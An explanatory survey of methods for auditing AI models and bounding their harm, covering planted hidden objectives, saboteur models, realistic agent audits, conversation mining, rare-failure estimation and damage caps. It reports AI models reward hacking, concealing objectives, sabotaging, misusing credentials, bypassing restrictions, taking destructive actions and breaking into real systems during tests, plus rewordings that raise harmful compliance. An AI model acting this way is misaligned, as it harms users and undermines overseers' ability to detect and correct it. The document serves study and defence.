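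An auditor who suspects that a model relies on a particular part of an image can hide that part and see whether the prediction changes. Age or sex is harder to hide because it affects the whole image. A model can also encode a patient's age without using it to make a diagnosis. Researchers can instead train several versions of the model that encode age to different degrees. If the gap in accuracy between older and younger patients grows as the encoding gets stronger, the model is probably using age as a shortcut. This test requires access to the training process, which a hospital that buys a finished product rarely has.

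Software can also suggest what to test. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that guesses which visual cues a model relies on, then tests and revises its guess. The agent found that CLIP, a widely used image model, recognised teachers partly by the classroom around them. It works on any model that gives images a score, so it could in principle examine medical models.

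### Tracing behaviour to inputs and training examples

Attribution methods examine a decision the model has already made. An auditor can calculate how much each part of the input contributed to that decision and display the result as a heat map. On a chest X-ray, a bright spot over a metal token would be an obvious warning. A heat map is less useful if the shortcut is spread across the image, such as a slight difference in brightness between two hospitals' machines. It also shows which areas influenced the decision but not which features in those areas mattered, so a bright spot over the lung could reflect either a sign of disease or a chest drain.

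Other methods trace behaviour to training examples. Each example has a gradient, a list of numbers describing how training on it would change the model. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, compare the gradients of training examples with those of harmful answers. In simplified form, the score of an example z is

average of g(z) · g(a) over harmful answers a

Here g is the gradient, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If a harmful answer has the gradient (3, 1), an example with the gradient (2, 1) scores 7, while one with (1, −2) scores 1. Training on the first example would push the model further towards the harmful answer than training on the second. Real gradients contain billions of numbers, so the method compresses them and uses only the last four blocks of the network.

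Reddy and colleagues tested the method on models that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. In a Mistral model, a random example of insecure code scored higher than a random example of secure code 86.5% of the time. In a Qwen model, it did so only 60.4% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

They also scored a public training set using unsafe answers as the target, then removed the highest-scoring fifth. Models trained on the rest were harder to trick into giving harmful answers, and the success rate of one automated attack fell by up to 22%. Much of the removed data looked harmless, including arithmetic word problems and failed attempts to use software tools, so a person reading it would have had little reason to delete it.

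Some bad examples also do much more damage than others, so counting the bad examples in a dataset is a poor way to predict the harm. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one 5% of the harmful data produced misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, while training on a different 5% produced them 20% of the time.

This kind of attribution works backwards from harmful answers, so somebody must already have seen the behaviour or guessed what it would be. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to predict misalignment before training begins. Their benchmark contains more than 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on a given dataset would make it more deceptive, more flattering or worse in some other way. Two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, did about as well as guessing. A system built for the task combined an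 AI agent's reading of the data with records of which faults had emerged in earlier training, and it was right 69.7% of the time on a balanced set of questions.

When Chen and colleagues removed the examples their system had flagged in a real dataset, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions used to measure misalignment, but improved little in open conversation. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that harmful training data can also pass screening.

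### Reading internal activity

An auditor who can examine a model's internal activity may be able to find a problem before the model misbehaves. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable subject. The auditor gives the model prompts and sees which features are active. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used this tool to identify features resembling a bad character, and their activity predicted which models had become misaligned.

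Signs of misalignment can appear in a model's internal activity before they appear in its answers. *Emergent misalignment evident in activations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes small models trained on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. Their internal activity changed when only 5% of the advice was bad, but the best tests of their answers did not detect a problem until the share reached 50%. The comparison was possible because the author knew what kind of misalignment to look for.

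Without that knowledge, reading a model's internal activity has been less useful. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript of another model's behaviour and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change it. Some copies could also use one of three tools for reading the other model's activity. None of the tools made the predictions more accurate. Their output usually included both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but almost never identified that part of the prompt as the cause of the behaviour.

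Most of the behaviours in that test were simple, such as coding mistakes, and their causes were often visible in the transcript. Internal tools might help more with a model that hides its aims. Karvonen and colleagues still treat the result as a warning for Anthropic, which uses such tools in its published safety assessments. They recommend treating claims about causes as suggestive unless someone has tested them by changing the prompt or the model's internal activity.

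### Audits with a known answer

A search for unknown behaviour is hard to judge because nobody knows what it missed. Researchers therefore plant a behaviour in a model and ask other people to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and co-authors gave a model a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking, and trained it not to reveal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it.

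Such contests take a lot of expert time, and no team can play the same one twice. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that attempted the same task with chat, interpretability tools and a way to search the training data. Working alone, the agent succeeded 13% of the time, and it often failed because it became fixed on an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Ten independent attempts at 13% each would include at least one success about 75% of the time, so the agents may have missed the same things or failed to recognise a correct finding.

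In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours. One model subtly favoured Russia's interests, for example, and another gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The team also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model, made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
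|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that makes the model continue many pieces of text | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that makes the model write the user's side of many chats | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus a change to internal activity meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The last tool made the agent less successful, partly because it led models to admit to faults they didn't have. Other tools found useful evidence, but the agent failed to interpret it. For example, one model cheated on programming tests by writing in the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

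Audits also succeeded more often when models had learned the planted behaviour from documents describing it than when they had learned it from examples. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest. Unspecified behaviour in real models usually comes from examples or rewards, with no document describing it, so the higher figure is probably too optimistic for them. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely during training.

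Audits do better when a model does not conceal its behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal the sabotage.

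### Making the test look real

Most current auditing tools use one AI model to test another. Anthropic has released Petri, which invents situations, plays the other people in them and looks for bad behaviour, and Bloom, which builds a set of tests for a trait the user names. Anthropic has also studied introspection adapters, a form of extra training that helps a model report behaviours it has learned. Automated auditors can run thousands of conversations, but *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) warns that the behaviour they elicit can depend on the context they are given.

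Capable models also increasingly recognise artificial tests and behave differently in them. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, address this by starting from the record of a real coding session. An auditing model then continues the session towards a situation in which the tested model could exceed its instructions. In 900 audits, the tested models mentioned being tested no more often than in real sessions.

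The three models Lim and Neo tested had different weaknesses. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most likely to misuse a colleague's login details, GPT-5.6 Terra to bypass restrictions on files, and Kimi K3 to treat a question about a problem as an instruction to fix it. An audit of only one of these behaviours would have given a misleading ranking of the models. Although the sessions were real, the researchers chose which behaviours to steer towards.

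### Searching real conversations

Users put models in situations that no auditor would think of. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, January 2026) describes an OpenAI method for learning from these situations. Where users' settings allow it, AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood worsened. They then assess whether ChatGPT's behaviour could have caused the change, and group similar cases.

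Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's specification. Suppose the mood worsens in 10% of 100,000 conversations, and violations occur in 4% of those and 2% of the rest. The judges would find 400 violations in the 10,000 conversations that worsened, reading 25 conversations per violation instead of the 50 they would need to read elsewhere. But the other 90,000 conversations would contain another 1,800 violations.

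The method can find faults that no one had listed. In one conversation, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet command to delete certain data. ChatGPT did not ask what the user meant and supplied code that removed whole rows. The judge could identify the mistake because the user came back to complain that all the data had gone.

As that example also shows, the method's main limit is that it finds harm after it has begun. It may miss harm that pleases the user, such as flattery, or harm to someone outside the conversation. In another case, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, which may have been part of a romance scam. The judges noticed it only because the user sounded distressed, and Sheahan calls it a fortunate catch.

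More capable models are better at finding problems in conversations. On a set of conversations labelled by human experts, GPT-5 found more of the real problems than o3 and raised fewer false alarms. o3 did better than o1, a model about a year older than the study. Companies can therefore search old records again as their models improve, though this does not help users who have already lost their data.

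### What each search costs

Searching a specification for contradictions takes little effort because the document contains a limited number of statements. Ahmed and colleagues counted 46 in OpenAI's document, which make 1,035 possible pairs, and a few people could read every pair. Checking every situation is harder. Zhang and colleagues used 3,307 values, which make about 5.5 million pairs, and sampled 150,000 of those pairs, or about 3%.

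The time needed to find learned behaviour depends mostly on whether the auditor already knows what to look for. Given a set of harmful answers for comparison, Reddy and colleagues' method processed 939,343 training examples in about an hour on eight specialised chips. Without such examples, a search can take years, as it did when Lighthouse Reports investigated welfare models.

One set of incidents involved both kinds of search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The test instructions said the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

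Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed some of the relevant records, and the company did not discover the fourth incident, from January 2026, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, a rate of about one incident per 120 million transcripts. Someone could have discovered that the instructions were false before any of the tests began by checking whether the test machine could open a web page.

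## Whether the harm from unspecified behaviour can be bounded

Unlike an audit, which finds particular faults, a bound limits how often a system fails or how much damage it does, and it covers failures that nobody has thought of. With a good enough bound, a developer could decide whether to release a model without knowing everything it had learned. Statisticians can calculate such bounds, but most bounds depend on an assumption about how people will use the system, and learned correlations tend to do harm when that assumption is wrong.

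### Ten thousand clean tests

The simplest bound needs only a record of tests. If a system fails in a fraction p of cases, it passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with n clean tests, set that probability to 5%:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small

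If a system passes n tests without a failure, the statistical rule of three gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, n clean tests in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%. At a million uses a day, that allows up to 300 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 3 million tests without a failure.

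Testers can use this rule without a list of possible failures, but they have to recognise a failure when they see one. If they notice only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. If they never notice some kind of failure, clean tests put no limit on how often it happens.

### When use differs from testing

The rule of three also requires the tests to contain the same mix of cases as real use. If no case is more than k times as common in use as in testing, the limit rises to 3k/n, because at worst every case that makes the system fail is k times as common. If k is 100, a system that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still fail in up to 3% of uses, or 30,000 times a day at a million uses a day.

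In the earlier example of cows and camels, cows on sand made up 2.5% of the photographs but 50% of the farmer's animals, so k was 20. The model that relied only on the ground had an error rate of 5% in testing. Multiplying by 20 gives a limit of 100%, which is correct but uninformative, because no error rate can exceed 100%. The actual error rate on the farm was 50%.

k can't be worked out from test data alone, because it also depends on how the model will be used. For a case that never appears in testing, k has no upper limit. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), a talk on work at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. People who try to break a model can also make k very large, because once they find a request that works, they can send it as often as they like.

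Even an innocent rewording of a request can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, and estimated how likely several small models were to comply. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For one rewording with the same meaning, the chance was 19%. Someone who tested only the original wording 10,000 times would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers and set an upper limit of 0.03% on the chance of one, which is more than 600 times too low for the other wording.

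### Setting a level of caution

Many systems have a setting that makes them more cautious, such as the level of risk at which a medical model refers a patient to a doctor. Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and co-authors introduced in 2022, is a way to choose that setting. It requires n past cases with known outcomes and a measure of loss that never exceeds some maximum B and never rises as the system becomes more cautious. The developer picks the least cautious setting for which

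(total loss on the n past cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α.

Suppose a hospital has 999 past X-rays and counts a loss of 1 whenever the model clears a patient who has pneumonia. To keep such misses to 1% of patients, the hospital needs (misses + 1) / 1,000 to be at most 0.01, so it can accept a model setting that gives up to nine misses on those X-rays. Angelopoulos and co-authors used this method to limit the average share of a polyp that a model missed in images of the bowel.

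The guarantee is useful because nobody has to know how the model works. If the model relies on a metal token instead of the lungs, it will make more mistakes on the past cases, and the hospital will have to choose a more cautious setting. But the guarantee holds only if the next patient could equally well have been one of the 999. It fails if the hospital moves the model to a clinic with different tokens. It also applies only to the average across patients, so the model could miss far more than 1% in one group and less than 1% in the rest.

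### Training for the worst-off group

Another approach protects against changes in the mix of cases by considering each type separately. The photographs of cows and camels fall into four groups, one for each combination of animal and ground. The model that looks only at the ground is right 95% of the time overall, but always wrong about cows on sand and camels on grass. Suppose another model uses the animals' outlines and is right 90% of the time in every group. Ordinary training would favour the first model, because it makes fewer mistakes in total. Worst-group training would choose the second, because it looks for the model that minimises

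the largest, over all groups, of the average loss in that group

If a model's error rate is at most 10% in every group, it is at most 10% in any mixture of the groups. The farmer could therefore put every cow on sand and the error rate would still be at most 10%, so the bound no longer depends on k.

The rule of three also works for several groups at once if the 3 is replaced with a larger number, which is about 4.4 for 95% confidence about four groups together. If each group has 2,500 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.18% for any mixture of the four groups. Pooling the same 10,000 tests gives a limit of 0.03% if the mixture stays the same, but 3% if k is 100.

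All of this requires someone to name the groups, as auditors must when they compare error rates. A cow in snow belongs to none of the four groups, so the bound doesn't cover it. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues also found a practical difficulty when they tried worst-group training in 2019 on photographs of birds against land or water. Large networks could fit nearly all their training examples, including the rare ones, and still do badly on new examples from the rare groups. The method worked much better when the researchers also restricted how closely the networks could fit the data.

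### Forecasting the worst request

Developers could also try to extrapolate from small tests to large deployments. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model's answers vary. A request that the model has just refused may still succeed one time in 10,000. For each test request, they therefore estimate the probability p that it produces the unwanted behaviour, and look at how the highest p grows with the number of requests, n. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests the pattern

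−ln p = c / nˢ

Jones and colleagues fit the constants c and s to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose −ln p halves whenever the number of requests rises tenfold.

| Requests | −ln p | Highest probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% |

A developer who had tried 1,000 requests would probably have seen no failure, but should expect one of the next 100,000 to cause a failure about one in every seven times it is sent.

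Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models that are now old. When they used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all their settings for this measure, 34% of forecasts were too low, so such a forecast can't serve as an upper limit. They also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single request is likely to work. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 63%.

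Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so Jones and colleagues usually calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence as a proxy for the probability of giving the same information in any wording. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the probability of any answer that a judge would call harmful. They then used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close.

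But that split was random, so the two sets of requests differed only by chance. Jones and colleagues also assume that requests in use come from the same source as those in testing, though they acknowledge that attackers may adapt. A 2026 post, *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, adds that a pattern fitted across many prompts may describe the collection of prompts more than the model. A different collection might then give a different forecast for the same model.

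### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures are so rare that sampling at random would hardly ever find one. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard remedy. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers often, sample from that version, and correct for the change:

estimated probability = average of h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if the judge calls answer x harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model gives that answer, and q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version gives it. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version gives it half the time. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 250 contain the answer, and each counts as 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The average over all 500 is about 0.0001, which matches the original model's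 probability of giving that answer. Sampling the original model 500 times would probably have produced no harmful answer.

The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave its single most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times for the brute-force estimates, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

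In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study a different source of rarity, in which the model always gives its most likely output but the input that triggers a failure is rare. They estimated how often a random input would make very small language models, of one to four layers, choose a particular word or word fragment. To check the estimates, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through the models. Some of their methods search for inputs that produce the target. Another method records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts and recombines parts from different records, so that 1,000 records yield a million artificial ones.

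*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) retested these methods on outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The searches often found nothing and returned an estimate of zero. Recombination avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest outputs, because it treats the two parts as independent. Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into stages. If each of six stages has a 1 in 10 chance given the one before, the event has a chance of one in a million. This method was often more accurate when the scoring penalised high and low estimates about equally, but recombination did better when it penalised low estimates more. For someone who wants a limit on harm, an estimate that is too high is safer than one that is too low, and an estimate of zero is the worst error.

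Most of these methods look for a kind of failure that someone has already defined. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement a little. The method pauses the model while it is writing many answers, copies the unfinished ones that seem to be heading towards harm, and drops some of the others. If it makes ten copies of an answer that counted for 1/1,000 of the total, each copy counts for 1/10,000, so the final estimate is correct on average.

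Because every word still comes from the original model, researchers can reuse the sampled answers when their definition of harm changes. In one test, Liu and colleagues widened the definition to cover more than six times as many outputs. Estimates from the old samples were off by 1% to 14%, compared with about 60% for two methods built around the original definition. The method's ordinary efficiency was only modestly better than that of plain sampling, at best about 2.2 times as high in their main comparison.

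Researchers at the Alignment Research Center are trying to avoid sampling altogether. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate how the averages, variances and more complex statistics of a network's activity change from layer to layer. For some networks with 256 units per layer, this was more than 100 times as efficient as sampling, and the advantage grew for rarer events. But the networks were untrained, with random weights, and the inputs were random noise. A trained model may have the kind of irregular structure that these calculations leave out.

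All these methods reduce the number of samples needed, which has the same effect as making n much larger, but none of them reduces k.

### Predicting an agent's next choice

If an agent chooses actions to achieve a goal, its past choices may help an observer narrow down what it will do in a new setting. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer can predict this way. They assume that the agent picks whatever it expects to work best, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where people have observed it.

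In Bellot and colleagues' example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the observed setting, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the AI prefers B. It then treats patients whose blood pressure another drug holds at a level that 40% of the earlier patients had. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit every earlier observation equally well. In one, A would work for 20% of the new patients and B for 80%, while in the other, A would work for 80% and B for 40%. Because the AI's model of the world is also underspecified, an observer can't tell which of the two it has learned, and the AI could choose either treatment.

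In other cases, the observer can rule something out. If the observer has no other information about the new patients, the condition for ruling out A is

S_B > S_A + (1 − P)

P is the share of earlier patients with that blood pressure. S_A and S_B are the shares of all patients who had that blood pressure and recovered on A and B respectively. The left side is B's recovery rate in the worst case, where B would have failed for everyone with a different blood pressure. The right side is A's recovery rate in the best case, where A would have worked for all of those people. In the example, 0.4 is not greater than 0.2 + 0.6, so the AI might still choose A. If P were 0.9, S_A 0.3 and S_B 0.8, the left side would be 0.8 and the right side 0.3 + 0.1, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose A.

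Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who knows only that something has changed, and not how, cannot rule anything out, however much data they have from the original setting. Watching the agent in several settings helps, as does information about the new patients. The bounds weaken if the agent has learned a proxy for the intended goal, and disappear if nobody knows how closely the proxy follows that goal. Inner misalignment therefore makes it more likely that a system will need a bound and harder to find one.

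### Harm compared with what

Limiting how badly a system behaves requires a definition of harm. Counting bad outcomes isn't enough, because some of them would have happened anyway. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action, such as no treatment:

harm = average of max(0, U₀ − U)

U is how well off the person is after the action, and U₀ is how well off they would have been under the default. Taking the maximum prevents some people's gains from cancelling out other people's losses.

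Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so the survival rate is the same, but half of the patients it kills would have lived without it. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

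Training a system only to maximise survival does not favour treatment 1. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for harm from the objective, and prove that methods that can't account for what would have happened otherwise will choose needlessly harmful actions after certain distributional shifts.

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment, so survival rates don't determine the harm. They do limit it. If a share S of people do well after the action and a share S₀ would do well under the default, then

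max(0, S₀ − S) ≤ harm ≤ min(S₀, 1 − S)

Bellot and colleagues apply such limits to the harm that an agent expects to cause. The version here follows from their definition of harm, because the formula printed in their paper appears to describe how often both actions would succeed. For both treatments, S is 0.8 and S₀ is 0.5, so the harm lies between 0 and 0.2, and we can't tell from the survival rates which treatment kills people.

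The upper limit is still useful because the share of people harmed can't exceed the failure rate, 1 − S. If 10,000 tests without a failure show that the failure rate is at most 0.03%, then at most 0.03% of people can end up worse off than under the default, as long as use resembles testing.

The amount of harm can depend considerably on the choice of default. Rotterdam's model harmed everyone it wrongly singled out if the default is no fraud investigations at all, but only those of them whom a random choice would have spared if the default is choosing people at random.

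### Proofs about code

Coded rules sometimes allow a much stronger guarantee. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property for every possible input. A programmer could prove that the rule never accepts an animal under one metre tall as a cow, whatever its exact height or location. The proof holds however common short animals are in use, so it requires no assumption about k.

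Such proofs have taken too much work for most software. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make them much easier to produce and more common. The work suits AI because a small program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones, so a model that gets a proof wrong has to try again.

A proof can cover less than people might assume. For example, proving that a program won't crash from memory errors doesn't establish that it gives the right answers.

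A proof shows only that code meets its specification, so any error in the specification remains. For example, a programmer could have proved that a laboratory's software multiplied every Black patient's estimated kidney function by exactly 1.159. The software would have met this specification and still delayed transplants.

Learned behaviour has the opposite problem, because there is often no precise statement to prove. To verify that a classifier recognises cows, someone would have to define mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a cow, and with such a definition there would be little need to train a model. Researchers can prove narrower statements about some networks, such as that a tiny change to an image will not change the answer, but such a proof can also hold for a model that identifies cows only by the ground in the image.

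### Limiting the damage

Developers can instead limit what a model is able to do, using ordinary code that they can inspect and perhaps verify. If a system can take at most a actions a day, each action can do at most m of damage, and someone will stop it within t days, then

total damage ≤ a × m × t

Suppose a shop lets a chatbot issue refunds, but the payment software allows at most 100 refunds a day, each up to $50. If staff check the accounts every week, the shop can lose at most $35,000 before anyone notices a problem. The shop can work out this limit without knowing what the model learned, and it holds even if every refund is a mistake and customers behave nothing like the people who tested the chatbot.

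Keeping actions reversible reduces m. The ChatGPT user who lost whole rows of a spreadsheet would have lost only a little time if the program had kept the old version. But people have to notice the mistake while they can still reverse it, and some consequences are permanent. Australia cancelled the Robodebt debts but could not reverse the suicides. Some kidney patients died before anyone could correct their waiting time.

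The limit is also a specification, so it can contain an error. The shop's $35,000 figure is wrong if the chatbot can also issue gift vouchers and nobody capped those. In the security tests that Anthropic investigated, isolation from the internet was supposed to contain the models' actions, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Testers can at least check limits of this kind directly, by trying to issue a voucher or open a web page, without searching through the model's behaviour.

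Such limits also make a capable system less useful. The shop's staff, for example, have to handle every refund above $50 themselves. Capping payments or keeping deleted files is easy, but m is much harder to estimate for a chatbot that gives medical or legal advice, because the damage depends on what the reader does with the advice.

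## Whether the balance changes as models become more capable

Each side expects its own kind of error to become more dangerous as models improve. A better optimiser should find more ways to score well on a flawed reward, and a more competent model that has misgeneralised its goal should do more damage pursuing it. If both are right, total harm could rise while the balance between the two stays the same. The evidence is thin, and much of it comes from small experiments or from reasoning about models that do not exist yet.

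### Stronger agents and flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the experiment that Skalse and colleagues cite. They tested nine flawed rewards across a video game called Riverraid and simulations of road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19 and insulin treatment for diabetes. In each environment, they varied the agent's capability, mainly by making its network larger. They trained the agents on a flawed reward and scored them on both that reward and the true one.

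In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car that has to join a busy road. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded average speed. Agents with smaller networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car before it reached the road and left it there.

Suppose ten cars are driving along a one-kilometre stretch and an eleventh is waiting to join. If it merges, all eleven travel at 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds. If it doesn't, the other ten travel at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds, but the eleventh is still waiting after ten minutes. Keeping the eleventh car waiting raises the average speed from 20 to 22.7 metres per second, but it also raises the average journey time from 50 seconds to more than 90.

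Larger networks did worse on the true reward in all five cases of hacking, and in four of them performance dropped suddenly at a certain size.

The type of mistake seems to matter. The true reward fell in only one of the four cases where the specified reward included the right considerations but weighted them wrongly. It fell in four of the five cases where the specified reward measured the wrong thing or covered only part of the road network. This fits the earlier farm example, in which overvaluing the harvest by 10% did the farmer very little harm but leaving out the soil did a lot. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, though, and in Riverraid a wrong weight lowered the true reward once the agent trained long enough.

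A flawed reward does no harm while the best way to earn it is also a good way to do the task, and greater capability can then help. In another Riverraid experiment, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the ordinary game score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, so they survived longer and scored more points.

These agents were tiny by current standards, and the researchers deliberately gave them flawed rewards. The theorem from Marklund and colleagues covers the opposite extreme, an agent that optimises a fixed proxy almost perfectly. Today's leading models are between the two.

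### Fewer failures, more access

More capable models can misbehave less often than older ones. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports destructive actions in 18% to 25% of cases in one coding test, compared with 40% to 48% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos Preview getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. Anthropic wrote in a risk assessment that it did not believe Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, had dangerous coherent goals, but that it had seen the model willing to take misaligned actions to complete tasks.

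Harm can grow even as the failure rate falls, because people use better models more often and for tasks where failures do more damage. If a new model fails half as often as the old one, but people use it twice as much and each failure does ten times the damage, the expected harm is ten times greater.

The comparison with Opus 4.6 can't isolate the effect of capability either, because developers change their training methods from one model to the next. Anthropic's reward-hacking study showed that a single line in the training instructions can determine whether cheating leads to wider misbehaviour.

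### Consistent errors and scattered errors

Another way to approach the question is to look at how models fail instead of how often. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether capable models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess", acting in ways that serve no goal at all. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

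Bias is the gap between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much its answers differ when it repeats a task. Suppose a shop needs 100 boxes and asks each of three models to place the order many times.

| Model's orders | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 90 or 110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
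| 100 or 120, equally often | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |

The last column shows error-incoherence, the study's term for how unpredictably a model fails. A model with a low figure makes the same mistake each time, as one might expect if it had the wrong goal. The failures of a model with a high figure look more like industrial accidents.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The share of error that came from variance grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

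Longer attempts at a question had more scattered errors than shorter attempts at the same question, though the two groups were about equally accurate. This comparison controls for question difficulty, which could otherwise explain the pattern because harder questions take longer. Deliberately allowing a model more reasoning, however, made errors slightly more consistent in every model except Sonnet 4.

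Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

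Averaging several attempts makes errors less scattered. If the shop averages four independent orders from the last model in the table, the variance falls from 100 to 25 but the bias stays the same, so the shop still orders about ten boxes too many. An agent acting in the world often can't average this way, because it can't take back the first attempt.

### What remains when other errors shrink

The study goes on to divide bias itself into two parts:

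bias = (model's average behaviour − what training rewards) + (what training rewards − what developers intended)

Hägele and colleagues worry that, where the training objective is poor, error from the specification will dominate as better models reduce both error from learning and variance. They conclude that reward hacking and misspecified goals deserve relatively more attention.

The stock example shows how improving a model could expose a mistake in the reward. Suppose the right order is 100 boxes but the reward favours 110. An early model might order 100 by mistake, and a better model would then order the full 110. Something similar happened in the traffic simulation, where only the larger networks learned to exploit the difference between speed and journey time.

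But Hägele and colleagues did not measure this second part of the bias. They chose tasks with clear correct answers, and believe that flawed rewards played no meaningful role in them. Their experiments show how other errors change. The claim that specification errors will matter more is a forecast about which errors will remain. It also depends on variance continuing to fall, and variance fell only slowly on the hardest questions.

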